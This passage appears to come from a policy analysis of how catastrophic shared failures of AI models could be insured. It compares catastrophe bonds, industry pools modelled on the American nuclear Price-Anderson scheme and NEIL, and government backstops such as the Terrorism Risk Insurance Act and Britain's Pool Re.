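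Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that the companies that build the most advanced models sponsor such bonds themselves. Past catastrophe bonds have carried risk multiples of roughly two to five times the expected loss, and Reti and Weil assume that AI would need more. Their formula for the coupon is:

Coupon = expected loss + expected loss × risk multiple

With an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of four to six, the coupon is 10% to 14%. If five companies each paid $10m a year, their $50m would support $350m to $500m of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years. A $5bn market would equal a sixth of the $30bn shock.

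The same formula gives a rough price for covering the whole shock. The hypothetical failure happens once in 100 years, so the expected loss is 1% a year and the coupon would be 5% to 7%, or $1.5bn to $2.1bn a year on $30bn. If the 10,000 firms split this evenly, each would pay $150,000 to $210,000 a year to insure against a shared failure that costs them an average of $30,000 each a year.

Reti and Weil also want the bonds to make AI safer. Each company's coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices, so careless companies would pay more. The main objection is that investors know far less than the companies about what might go wrong. Trout and colleagues argue that somebody would still have to do a costly risk assessment before selling a bond, so bonds can't replace safety standards, audits and underwriting. Reti and Weil partly agree and would require companies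 to publish risk measures and submit to outside audits.

Audits would narrow the gap between what AI developers and investors know, but a developer that knew something worrying about its next model would still have the strongest reason to buy cover at the going price. Investors would expect that and charge every developer more. Reti and Weil say weak demand for the bonds would be a sign that a catastrophe is more likely than people had assumed, but it could equally mean that investors don't trust the sellers. The problem would be smaller if the deployers' insurers sponsored the bonds, because they know little more about the models than investors do.

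A bond of this kind covers what the AI provider owes. Under standard contracts, providers would owe the 3,000 firms in the example at most $180m, so most of the payout would go to victims who had no contract with the provider. Unlike a hurricane, an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of investors' other holdings. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares, though the cost of that bet would presumably raise the coupon they demand.

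### After the first shock

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers and reinsurers more than $30bn at the time, about as much as the hypothetical shock. Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of that. American commercial policies had generally covered terrorism without charging separately for it, much as many policies today cover AI without mentioning it.

Most reinsurance contracts run for a year, and when they came up for renewal after the attack, many on 1 January 2002, reinsurers excluded terrorism. Insurers were unwilling to carry the risk alone, and by early 2002 they had permission from 45 states to exclude it as well. Trout and colleagues explain that building projects stalled because banks required insurance as a condition of their loans and borrowers could no longer meet it. Private capital was enough to cover the first attack, but little was available for a second.

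The damage done by the withdrawal is harder to measure. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks to the American economy at about $150bn in 2026 dollars, including $42bn of destroyed property and $14bn for the lives lost. They attribute most of the total to fear changing how consumers behaved, and say only that the retreat of insurers didn't help. They also warn that an AI catastrophe with $100bn of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output, but this is a guess about an unprecedented event, based on comparisons with cyber scenarios.

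Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) draw a more hopeful lesson from the same events. They write that insuring terrorism seemed a lost cause in the autumn of 2001 and is now a thriving business across the United States. But the recovery came after Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses, so it doesn't show that private insurers would have returned without that help. Carpenter and colleagues also mention a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that would cost more than $240bn, or 30% of all the reinsurance capital that Aon counts.

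### Why catastrophe cover is expensive

High prices after a disaster eventually attract new money. Economists have tried to explain why cover for the largest disasters stays scarce and costs several times the average loss even in calm periods.

Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell argued in 1997 that the difficulty is matching steady premiums with losses that may come once in decades. In the earlier example, the insurer of all 10,000 firms collects about $3.15bn a year and pays out about $0.7bn in a year without a shared failure. If it could keep the remaining $2.4bn every year, it would have $30bn after a little over twelve years. But under accounting rules it can't set aside reserves for a disaster that hasn't happened, so the money counts as profit. The insurer pays tax on that profit, shareholders ask for dividends, and a company that keeps the cash instead becomes a takeover target.

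In 2001, Kenneth Froot examined why insurers bought so little reinsurance against the largest disasters, where in theory it is most valuable. He weighed eight explanations and found two most convincing: raising outside capital was costly, which kept supply short, and established reinsurers had enough market power to keep prices high.

Since then outside investors have come in on a large scale, and alternative capital is now about 18% of Aon's total. That should have weakened the reinsurers' market power, and buyers are getting better terms this year, but profits are still high. Reinsurance News reports Aon's estimate that reinsurers earned an annualised return of 15.5% on shareholders' money in the first half of 2026, well above their cost of capital. This fits Froot's account, although selling disaster cover always looks very profitable in years without a huge disaster. Slides from a panel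 held by NAIC (2026), the association of American state insurance regulators, give an explanation more favourable to reinsurers, that the services they provide can make even expensive cover worth buying.

Carolyn Kousky and Roger Cooke argued in 2012 that catastrophe cover can fail even without market power or awkward accounting rules. They pointed out that extreme disaster losses are more common than a normal distribution would suggest, that different kinds of loss tend to become extreme together, and that tiny correlations between policies add up across a large portfolio. An insurer then needs so much capital to stay solvent that the premium can exceed what a sensible customer would pay.

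Shared-model failures probably have all three features, including the tiny correlations that had such a large effect in the earlier formula. If Kousky and Cooke are right, more capital and competition would lower the price only to a limited extent, and many firms would still refuse to buy insurance.

The staffing agency shows why. Insuring against the shared failure would cost it at least $150,000 a year at Reti and Weil's prices. The agency has a 0.3% chance each year of losing $10m in such a failure, but its owners can lose only the $3m they have in the business, so their average loss is $9,000 a year. Its creditors would lose the other $7m, but they have no say in whether it buys insurance.

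## Setting up a pool funded by deployers or AI providers

Most of the price of a catastrophe bond goes to paying outside investors for putting their money at risk. Members of a pool carry the risk themselves, so they don't have to pay anyone else to carry it.

Suppose the 10,000 invented firms agree to split the $30bn cost of a shared failure after it happens. Each owes $3m. The 3,000 firms with losses receive $10m each, so they end up $3m worse off instead of $10m. The other 7,000 pay $21bn between them towards those losses. The pool moves losses between firms but doesn't reduce the total, so if the failure cost all 10,000 firms $10m each, every firm would pay in $10m, receive $10m and be no better off.

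A pool can also spread a loss over time, for example by charging the staffing agency $300,000 a year for ten years. Charging the full $3m at once would wipe out the agency's owners, who have only $3m in the business, even if the agency used a different model that worked perfectly. The victims can't wait ten years, so someone has to lend the pool the money in the meantime.

### How American nuclear plants share the cost of an accident

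The oldest large scheme of this kind covers nuclear reactors. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 so that money would be available to pay the public after an accident, and so that fear of enormous claims would not keep private companies out of nuclear power. The amounts below are from July 2025 and come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

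| Damage to the public | Who pays | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first $500m | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $0.5bn |
| The next part | All 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158m each | $15.0bn |
| If that may not be enough | The same reactors, up to 5% more each | $0.75bn |
| Anything above about $16.3bn | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No amount set |

Each site's owner buys the first layer from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies, for an average of about $1.5m a year. The second layer is a retrospective premium, which owners pay only if damages from an accident exceed the first layer. In a $10bn accident, insurers would pay $500m and owners would owe $100m for each of the 95 reactors in the pool, including the damaged one. The pool covers the 94 operating reactors and a closed one in California.

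The owners' liability is capped at the total of these layers. In return, they accept all liability to the public for nuclear damage, and after a severe release they must give up most of their legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which avoids disputes over whether they cover such accidents without saying so.

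No reactor has to pay more than $24.7m a year, so the $100m would take just over four years to collect. All 95 together would pay at most about $2.3bn a year. If premiums arrive too slowly, the law requires the NRC to ask Congress to advance the money, or to borrow it from the Treasury if Congress has approved that. Later premiums repay the money with interest. The NRC must also guarantee the premiums of owners who can't pay, and it can secure its claim against the reactor and its revenues. The pool has something like a lender of last resort, although the cash still depends on a vote in Congress.

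### Above the limit

For large reactors, Price-Anderson commits the government only to consider paying claims above the liability limit. Trout and colleagues, who offer the law as a precedent for AI, overstate this commitment when they describe a three-tier scheme in which the government pays the third tier. Under the statute, in the U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it decides is necessary for full and prompt compensation. Within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the limit, the President must send Congress one or more compensation plans and suggest funding sources, which could include a new levy on the nuclear industry. The law sets aside no money and names no amount.

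In 1957 the US government agreed to pay up to $500m for a nuclear accident, on top of $60m of private insurance. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report that the NRC sent to Congress, explains that the retrospective premiums gradually replaced that commitment. It reached zero for large reactors in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the eightieth. For reactors of less than 100 megawatts, the government still has to pay for losses above the required insurance, up to a total of $560m. If the state is to cover a layer of AI losses, it should follow the 1957 version and set the amount in law.

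### What the scheme has paid, and what it may cost the public

Between 1957 and 2018, insurers paid about $522m over 243 alleged incidents, most of them under Price-Anderson policies. The largest was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which cost $42m in compensation and $29m in expenses. The insurers had money available for living costs by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003.

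All of that came from the first layer. No accident has triggered the retrospective premium, so the scheme has a good record on small claims, but no one has tested whether the operators of 95 reactors would pay $15bn on time. The limit might also be too low. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8bn, because each reactor's release would count separately.

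Critics call the limit a subsidy because owners don't have to insure against damage above it. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 *Results and Implications of the Analysis* puts the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. The published inputs don't produce that figure, because the accident it describes, which costs $500bn and happens three times in 100 million years, has an average cost of only $15,000 a year. The office warned against treating its estimate as precise, and calculated that even $6m a year would add only 1% to the cost of power.

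An older estimate of the nuclear subsidy, which Grist attributes to the US Energy Information Administration, is about $30m per reactor a year in 1991 dollars, or fifty times the Congressional Budget Office's estimate. The Congressional Budget Office counted only the average damage, and an insurer would charge more than that because it has to pay its investors. A cap on AI providers' liability would also be a subsidy, and it would be even harder to value, because engineers have at least modelled how reactors fail.

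### Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited

Price-Anderson compensates a nuclear plant's neighbours, but not its owner. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973m, and the NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06bn of insurance per site for stabilisation and decontamination. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells that cover. It is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, the utilities that run the plants. It also insures them against lost income when a plant has to shut down.

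NEIL aims to hold enough money for two losses at its full policy limit. If that money ran out, it could charge each member a retrospective premium of ten times its annual premium, which it has never done. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, so that they could pay this charge. These terms are in Bernews' *AM Best Revises Nuclear Electric's Outlooks* (2026), which reports the view of the rating agency AM Best.

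NEIL returns money to its members in good years and can stop doing so after a bad one, so it can build up money between disasters more easily than an insurer with outside shareholders can. A specialised mutual's results can still be uneven. NEIL made an underwriting loss in 2024, mostly because of wildfires, according to an AM Best statement on Business Wire.

NEIL has a loss prevention department and a panel of staff and contract nuclear engineers who work with members to reduce the risk of accidents. Commercial insurers do similar work. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes plant inspections that help set premiums and lead to recommendations. The NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also inspect plants. American Nuclear Insurers reinsures part of NEIL's cover, so the mutual doesn't bear all the risk.

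Members have a good reason to accept all this inspection, because a careless plant could leave every other owner with a bill.

### Who should belong to an AI pool

A pool of deployers has thousands of possible members, but many of them are small, and the premium would fall due when the members with losses could least afford it. If the 3,000 firms in the example couldn't pay their $3m each, the pool would raise $21bn instead of $30bn unless the other 7,000 paid about $4.3m each.

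American firms in one line of business could set up a pool without a new law. Since 1986, a federal act has let firms with similar liability risks jointly own an insurer, called a risk retention group. The group needs a licence from only one state to operate in all of them. Staffing agencies could use one to cover claims from rejected applicants, but the online retailer couldn't use one to cover its lost income, because the act allows only liability insurance. State guarantee funds, which protect customers of failed insurers, don't cover these groups. Similar firms are also likely to use similar software. If all the staffing agencies in a group screened applicants with the same model, a hidden error in it would affect them all at once.

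Providers are few but much larger than deployers, and they can prevent faults in their models. Under their contracts, though, they would owe the 3,000 firms at most $180m, so a $10bn provider pool would have little to pay for. Reactor owners are liable to the public by law, and their pool exists to meet that liability. A provider pool needs similar legal liability, or it needs to pay deployers a set benefit regardless of fault, as NEIL pays for its members' own losses.

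The best split is probably for each group to fund cover for the risks it controls. Providers should fund cover for faulty updates, hidden errors and weaknesses in the model. Deployers could pool the risk of losing income in an outage, since they decide how much of their business stops when the model does.

### When to collect, how to charge, and whether to compel

A pool that collects money beforehand has cash when a failure happens. Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer, has built a fund of more than £7bn this way, with a state guarantee behind it, according to Pool Re's *Annual Report* (2025). But a fund takes time to build. An AI pool that aimed for $10bn and collected $1bn a year would have only $3bn if the failure came after three years. Collecting money afterwards avoids tying it up in a fund, but depends on members still being able to pay. A new AI pool should combine the two methods,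 as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, NEIL, does.

The charges could follow several measures:

- Revenue is easy to audit. But open models account for far more usage than spending, so a charge on revenue would miss much of the exposure.
- Usage is closer to exposure, and providers already measure it to send out bills. But a model that drafts birthday messages may process as much text as one that pays invoices.
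- Tested risk rewards providers for safer models. It relies on tests that predict real losses, which nobody has shown for a shared failure, and providers would learn to do well on the tests.

Nuclear operators pay an equal share for each reactor, which works because large reactors are roughly alike. AI providers differ more, so a sensible start would be to charge them based on revenue, with a discount or surcharge for test results. That adjustment would grow as the tests prove reliable.

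A voluntary pool would tend to lose its safest members, who would pay for other members' failures and rarely collect. Nuclear reactor owners can't leave their pool, because membership is a condition of their licence. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a good insurer for leading AI developers is unlikely to appear unless insurance is mandatory. He wants the mandate to cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies leave out, and to bar developers from meeting it with an insurer they own alone.

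### A $10bn pool with five providers

In a hypothetical pool, five providers promise to pay a total of $10bn after a shared-model failure, enough to cover a third of the $30bn loss. In the last row, each provider pays in proportion to its share of enterprise spending in Menlo Ventures' survey. The largest has 55%, the next two have 31% and 9%, and two small providers are assumed to split the remaining 5%.

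| Case | Each solvent provider pays | Pool raises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five pay equal shares | $2bn | $10bn |
| The provider at fault is bankrupt, and nobody covers its share | $2bn | $8bn |
| The provider at fault is bankrupt, and the other four cover its share | $2.5bn | $10bn |
| Charges follow spending, and the largest provider is bankrupt | $0.25bn to $3.1bn | $4.5bn |

The provider at fault is the most likely to go bankrupt, since it would face lawsuits and lose customers at the same time. The nuclear pool loses about 1% of its money if one member can't pay. This pool would lose 20%, or 55% if charges are proportional to spending and the missing member is the largest provider. If the others had to cover that 55%, the second-largest provider would owe $6.9bn instead of $3.1bn, which might bankrupt it too.

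Collecting some of the money early would reduce the shortfall if a provider went bankrupt. If each provider paid in $500m at the start and promised another $1.5bn, the pool would have $2.5bn on the first day. With one provider bankrupt, it would raise $8.5bn in total, compared with $8bn from promises alone. At the 8% return that investors wanted in the earlier example, keeping the $2.5bn ready would cost each provider about $40m a year. Requiring collateral for each provider's full $2bn would eliminate the shortfall, but would cost each about $160m a year.

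How quickly the pool collects money also matters. If providers could pay in instalments at the same pace as reactor operators, the $10bn pool would collect less than $1.6bn in the first year.

### The proposed mutual for frontier developers

Trout and colleagues propose that the companies building the most advanced models set up a mutual, based on NEIL, to insure one another against catastrophes. It would be non-profit, spread good practice among its members and pay for safety research, which each company has reason to leave to the others. They stress that it must be independent enough of any single member to act as a check on all of them. Ordinary insurers and reinsurers would contribute expertise but not most of the money.

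They also discuss residual liability: if a catastrophe would bankrupt the company responsible, the rest of the industry would owe the unpaid part. This rule (the third row of the table) gives each developer a reason to care about the others' safety. They would combine it with strict liability for certain catastrophes, so that victims wouldn't have to prove fault, and they suggest channelling claims to one designated party. Catastrophe bonds and a government layer could sit alongside the mutual. They call the proportions in their diagram of these layers illustrative and leave the detailed design to a future paper.

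The proposal is aimed at disasters such as an engineered pandemic, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of control over an AI system, not at the retailer's three-day outage. That fits Trout's earlier article, which finds that insurers can do much less to improve safety where a product fails its own customers, because the seller already loses business. A provider with frequent outages would lose customers even without a mutual's inspections, but people who never bought the model can't put that pressure on a provider by switching.

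A mutual could improve safety a lot and still leave most deployers uncovered. Its founders would have to decide whether to add a layer of coverage for shared-model failures, which would happen more often and cost less than the disasters the mutual was designed for.

### Could it work for AI?

Five members are very few, as the bankruptcy figures show. The pool could recruit the big cloud companies and the largest software vendors, which also profit from the models, or buy reinsurance in case a member can't pay. One advantage of having few members is that each can watch the others closely and has a lot to lose. Mergers would shrink the pool. If two of the five AI providers merged and the charge per member stayed the same, it would lose $2bn. The nuclear pool has a similar problem, since it shrinks by $158m with each reactor that leaves, and the number of operating reactors in the United States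 fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

Rivals may also refuse to share what the pool needs to know. An inspector who understands a model's weaknesses may learn what the company plans to release next, and competition authorities would be suspicious if the main providers met to agree terms. The mutual could employ engineers who keep the findings confidential and show members only prices and required repairs. This would help, but engineers change jobs and could take what they know with them. Utilities share more easily because many sell power in different regions and so don't compete with each other.

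Trout and colleagues reply that AI companies already share a reputation, and that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt all of them. This argument is convincing for a catastrophe but weak for an ordinary outage, because the failed provider's customers move to its competitors, which may benefit.

A weak or foreign provider might stay outside the pool, and its model could be the one that fails. A reactor can't open without a licence, but a firm can download an open model from another country in minutes. The pool could limit its benefits to deployers that use members' models, and cloud providers could collect a charge on any other model they host. Neither measure would reach a firm that runs a non-member's model on its own computers. Such firms would have to buy insurance or bear their losses, and a pool that covered them would be paying for losses from models it had never inspected.

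The hardest difference to overcome is that reactors are easy to count. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites.

| | Reactors | AI deployments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number in the United States | 94 | Unknown |
| Who keeps a list | The NRC | Nobody |
| How fast the number changes | Over years | Daily |
| Where the damage falls | Mostly around one site | Wherever the model's users and their customers are |
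| Who hears the claims | The federal court for the district of the accident | Many courts and private arbitrators |

A provider pool can avoid part of this problem by counting providers and charging them based on audited revenue, without knowing where every model runs. But to pay claims, it would still need to know which model each firm used. The dental clinic in the first example doesn't know which model answers its phones, and the pool would have to check thousands of such claims. Firms could register their main models when they join, and the pool could refuse claims from those that hadn't. Registration would also produce the figures on dependence that insurers lack.

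The nuclear law has another rule worth copying. When a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, insurers and owners can pay out no more than 15% of it without the court's approval. The plan for distributing the rest must set money aside for injuries that people may not discover until later. Without a rule like this, retailers claiming for a week of lost sales could empty an AI pool years before applicants rejected by a biased model learned that they had a claim.

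## Adding a government backstop

The five providers' $10bn pool would pay at most a third of the hypothetical $30bn loss. The firms that suffered the loss would bear the other $20bn or more, unless the law commits the state to pay some of it.

### What a government can do that an insurer can't

A government can raise the money after a failure. In the earlier calculation, investors wanted 8% a year on nearly $27bn, or about $2.1bn a year, to keep money ready for a once-in-100-years failure. A government could instead borrow $30bn in the week after the failure. Repaying it over 30 years at 4% interest would cost about $1.7bn a year, and the payments would start only if the failure happened.

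A government can also recover the cost of a disaster through a levy, which people can't escape by changing insurers. An insurer that raises its prices to recover the same cost loses customers to rivals with no old losses. Florida uses a levy for hurricanes. Since 1993 it has required nearly all home insurers in the state to buy part of their reinsurance from a state fund, the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund. The storms of 2004 and 2005 used up the fund's money, so it issued about $2.65bn of bonds and repaid them through a surcharge of 1% to 1.3% on most property and casualty policies, including car insurance. The surcharge lasted from 2007 until the end of 2014.

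A backstop can also bring private insurers back, because an insurer that knows the most it can lose is more willing to quote a price. A government promise to pay the highest losses may therefore increase the private cover available for smaller ones.

### What the guarantee costs

The state's real advantage is smaller than the difference in interest rates. Investors ask for 8% because they might lose their money. A government can borrow at 4% because taxpayers cover its losses, so taxpayers bear the same risk without being paid for it. They would also have to pay at a bad time, since a failure large enough to reach the state's layer would probably reduce profits and tax receipts as well.

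A promise to pay the top $20bn of the hypothetical loss would cost the government an average of $200m a year, but a government that budgets in cash records none of that cost until it pays a claim. Jimi Grande of NAMIC, which represents mutual insurers, says the American terrorism backstop has supported a quarter-century of building "at no cost to the taxpayers". That is true of payments so far, but a guarantee has a cost even in years without claims.

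Politicians also find it hard to charge enough for government insurance. The federal flood insurance programme set premiums too low for the risk on many policies and borrowed from the Treasury after Hurricane Katrina and later storms. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16bn of that debt, but the programme still owed more than $20bn.

Finally, private reinsurers can't compete with a free guarantee. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorism and charges them nothing in advance. In the House debate on renewing the Act (Congressional Record, 2026), French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, argued that no insurer could price or absorb terrorism risk alone after the attacks of 2001. But Lloyd's said in a letter included in the same debate that it led the development of a separate American market for terrorism insurance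 within days of those attacks. The available cover was expensive, so Lloyd's role doesn't prove that the market would have recovered without help, but it does mean that the government had some private business to displace.

### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act divides a loss

Congress created the programme for three years and has renewed it ever since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. The rules below come from the statute as amended through 2019, which appears in the U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

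The Act requires every insurer that sells the relevant kinds of commercial policy to take part and to offer terrorism cover on terms that don't differ materially from its cover for other losses. Customers may refuse this cover, and the Act doesn't set the price. In 2002 the Act also voided terrorism exclusions already in force, including those that state regulators had approved. An insurer could restore one only if the customer agreed in writing or didn't pay the extra premium. A similar law for AI could cancel the exclusions that insurers have been adding since January 2026.

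Suppose an insurer collected $5bn in premiums last year on the kinds of policy the Act covers, and now owes $3bn in claims for an attack that the Treasury Secretary has certified as terrorism.

| Rule | Current setting | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programme threshold | Insured losses across the industry must exceed $200m in the year | Met by this insurer alone |
| Insurer's deductible | 20% of its covered premium in the previous year | $1.0bn |
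| Insurer's share above the deductible | 20% | $0.4bn |
| Federal share above the deductible | 80% | $1.6bn |
| Yearly cap | Neither the state nor an insurer that has met its deductible pays for insured losses above $100bn | Not reached |

The insurer pays $1.4bn in total and the state pays $1.6bn. NAMIC compares the $200m threshold to a light switch because it determines whether the state pays, but not how much.

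Setting the deductible as a share of premium suits large insurers with many lines of business. A specialist with $100m of covered premium would have a deductible of only $20m, so the state would start paying early. But if the specialist's losses reached $3bn, it would owe the deductible plus 20% of the rest, or $616m in total. That is more than six times its yearly premium, and it would probably fail. Most firms now selling AI cover are specialists, so an AI backstop would need to limit what they can sell or require them to hold more capital.

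**Recoupment.** The state must recover some of its payments through a surcharge on commercial policyholders, including those that never bought terrorism cover. The compulsory part follows a formula:

Levy = 1.4 × (R − what insurers paid themselves)

R is the smaller of the total insured loss and a figure for the whole market based on insurers' average combined deductibles. The market figure is now more than $40bn. In the example, if no other insurer had losses, R would be $3bn and the levy would be 1.4 × ($3bn − $1.4bn), or $2.24bn, so policyholders would repay $1.40 for every dollar the state paid out.

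Suppose instead that a huge attack causes $90bn of insured losses, of which insurers bear $50bn and the state $40bn, and that the market figure is $45bn. Insurers have paid more than the market figure, so there is no compulsory levy, and the Treasury decides how much of its $40bn to recover. The programme therefore lends money at a steep charge after moderate attacks, and can give it away only after the worst ones.

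### The same rules on the $30bn failure

Ten insurers like the one in the example, each with $3bn in claims, would together face the invented $30bn. They would pay $14bn and the state $16bn, and the compulsory levy would be $22.4bn. The market figure of more than $40bn is about a fifth of national covered premiums, so those premiums must exceed $200bn a year. The levy would therefore be at most 11% of one year's premiums, or less than 4% a year over three years.

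That result depends on every firm having full insurance. Under today's policies, insurers might pay only $6bn of the $30bn. Each of the same ten insurers would then pay $0.6bn, less than the $1bn deductible, so the state would pay nothing and the firms, their creditors and the claimants would still bear the other $24bn. This type of backstop protects insurers from very large claims. It helps uninsured firms only if they buy cover because insurers must offer it.

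The Act would also fail to cover some AI losses because it excludes some lines of insurance. In 2005 Congress removed professional liability insurance, the type most likely to pay the staffing agency's discrimination claims, from the programme.

### The 2026 renewal

No certified attack has ever triggered the US federal terrorism insurance programme, which expires on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own bill without a recorded vote late on 28 September, after its banking committee approved it 24 to 0. Insurers wanted an early decision because they were already negotiating policies that run past the end of 2027, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026).

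The two bills contain the same extension and new repayment dates. The House bill also raises the smallest loss that can count as a certified act from $5m to $10m, starting in 2029, and gives the Treasury deadlines for announcing and finishing a review. The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as its sponsors introduced it in April, changes only the dates. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* also describes the Senate's approach as a clean extension without the House's changes. Lloyd's and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the House bill, though both told the House they preferred a clean extension.

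By December the Senate's version was further along than the House's. Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings and Procurement* (2026) lists the Senate bill for a House vote on 8 December, among ten post office namings and other uncontroversial items. For such bills, the House uses a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. If the House passes the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president without the House's own reforms.

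Under present law, the Treasury must finish collecting the compulsory levy for an attack in 2026 by September 2029. The Senate's bill would move that deadline to September 2031. The government would have only a few years to collect under either deadline, and so would give up much of its ability to wait. One likely reason for the short deadlines is the way Congress measures cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House bill would raise spending and revenue by several billion dollars each and reduce the deficit by more than $1bn. A guarantee to insurers can appear to save money because the estimate counts the 140% levy, as long as the levy is collected within the period the office examines.

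Earlier renewals shifted more of the risk to insurers. The deductible rose from 7% of premium in 2003 to 20%, and the federal share of losses above it fell from 90% to 80%. This year's bills leave both unchanged. Hermann, an actuarial analyst at Verisk, notes that lawmakers defeated amendments that would have made insurers bear more. The House bill's sponsor put seven letters on the record, all from insurers, property owners, lenders and business groups that benefit from the guarantee. No group wrote on behalf of taxpayers, who bear the risk, which helps explain why the government still doesn't charge for the guarantee.

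### Pool Re

In Britain's terrorism backstop, a shared fund pays before the state does. The government and insurers created the fund, Pool Re, in 1993 after an IRA bombing campaign had driven commercial reinsurers out of the market. Insurers that choose to join sell terrorism cover with their commercial property policies, keep a fixed part of the losses and pass the rest to Pool Re for a premium.

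After members pay their own share, Pool Re pays from its fund and from private reinsurance. The Treasury has promised to cover any shortfall, without an upper limit. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee, which it has never needed to use, and would have to repay any money it drew out of later premiums.

| | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurers must take part | Yes | No |
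| Money collected before an attack | None | A fund of more than £7bn |
| State charges for its guarantee | No | Yes |
| Limit on the scheme | $100bn of insured losses a year | None |
| How the state gets its money back | A levy, partly at the Treasury's discretion | Repayment by Pool Re |

Pool Re is the better model for charging because the state is paid for its guarantee and a large sum from private payers is used before the state's money. But its fund took three decades to build, and a new AI scheme would have to rely on the state guarantee for years.

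Pool Re has also had to extend its cover to new kinds of loss. In 2018 it began to cover physical damage from cyber terrorism, as CSIS notes. That extension would cover a factory boiler that exploded because of a hacker, but not a shutdown of the factory's software. In 2017, police closed the area around Borough Market in London for more than a week after a terrorist attack. Traders whose buildings were intact lost income that Pool Re did not cover, because its cover required damage. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let Pool Re cover such losses. Most shared-model failures would cause no physical damage, so a scheme that copied Pool Re's original wording would miss nearly all of them.

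### Backstops that Congress did not adopt

The pandemic produced three rival American plans in 2020, and each assigned a different job to private insurers.

The Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, a House bill, was modelled on the terrorism programme but would have left insurers with a much smaller share of losses. Insurers that joined would have had a deductible of 5% of premium, and the state would have paid 95% of losses above it, up to a cap of $750bn. Insurers' trade associations, including NAMIC, replied with a plan in which insurers would bear no risk. Firms would have bought up to three months of support for payroll and other expenses from the government, through their usual insurance agents, and would have received a preset payment once an emergency was declared. The insurer Chubb proposed a compromise in which insurers would take a small share of the risk, which would grow over time.

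Congress passed none of them. The associations' objection to the first plan also applies to AI. They argued that a pandemic hits nearly every policyholder in the same months, so even a small share of the losses could ruin an insurer. The same groups support the terrorism programme, in which insurers bear a far larger share, because an attack usually damages a limited area. An AI scheme would have to set insurers' share somewhere between the two, depending on whether a shared failure would hit 30% of firms or nearly all of them.

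The dispute over cyberattacks is about what a backstop should cover. In 2022 GAO recommended that the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency assess whether catastrophic attacks warranted a federal insurance response. The Treasury asked for public comments that autumn, but Congress still hasn't created a programme. Hermann describes two options, changing the terrorism law or setting up a separate "cyber-TRIA". Changing the existing law would be quicker because the rules and staff are already in place. But that law covers a cyberattack only if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism, which would usually exclude attacks by criminals who want money and always exclude accidents. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, as are most of the shared-model failures in the earlier examples, so a backstop for AI would need a separate law or a much broader terrorism law.

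The INSURE Act, a 2024 House bill, would have set up a federal reinsurer for property insurers. In return, insurers would have had to offer policies that covered every type of natural disaster instead of leaving out floods or earthquakes. A similar condition is worth considering for AI, with the government reinsuring only insurers that agree to cover hidden errors and upstream failures along with the easier risks.

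### Three proposals for AI

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of cover for the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. A CSIS plan published in September 2026 would also place federal money above private insurance and an industry pool, but would have Congress prepare the backstop and hold it in reserve. China is taking a different route. On 2 March 2026, four of its government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, which name AI as a priority sector.

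| | Stetler | CSIS | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays first | Developers' compulsory insurers | Developers and their insurers, for roughly the first $500m | Insurers, the largest of them state-controlled |
| Who pays next | An industry pool | An industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars | Planned risk reserves |
| Where the state starts | Extreme losses | Above the industry pool | No clear line, since the state controls the largest insurer |
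| What the state demands in return | Compulsory insurance and safety conditions for eligibility | Private and industry money below its own | Support for priority industries |
| Main objection | Insurers may not be good at improving safety | The private market may not need it | It relies on state control of insurance |

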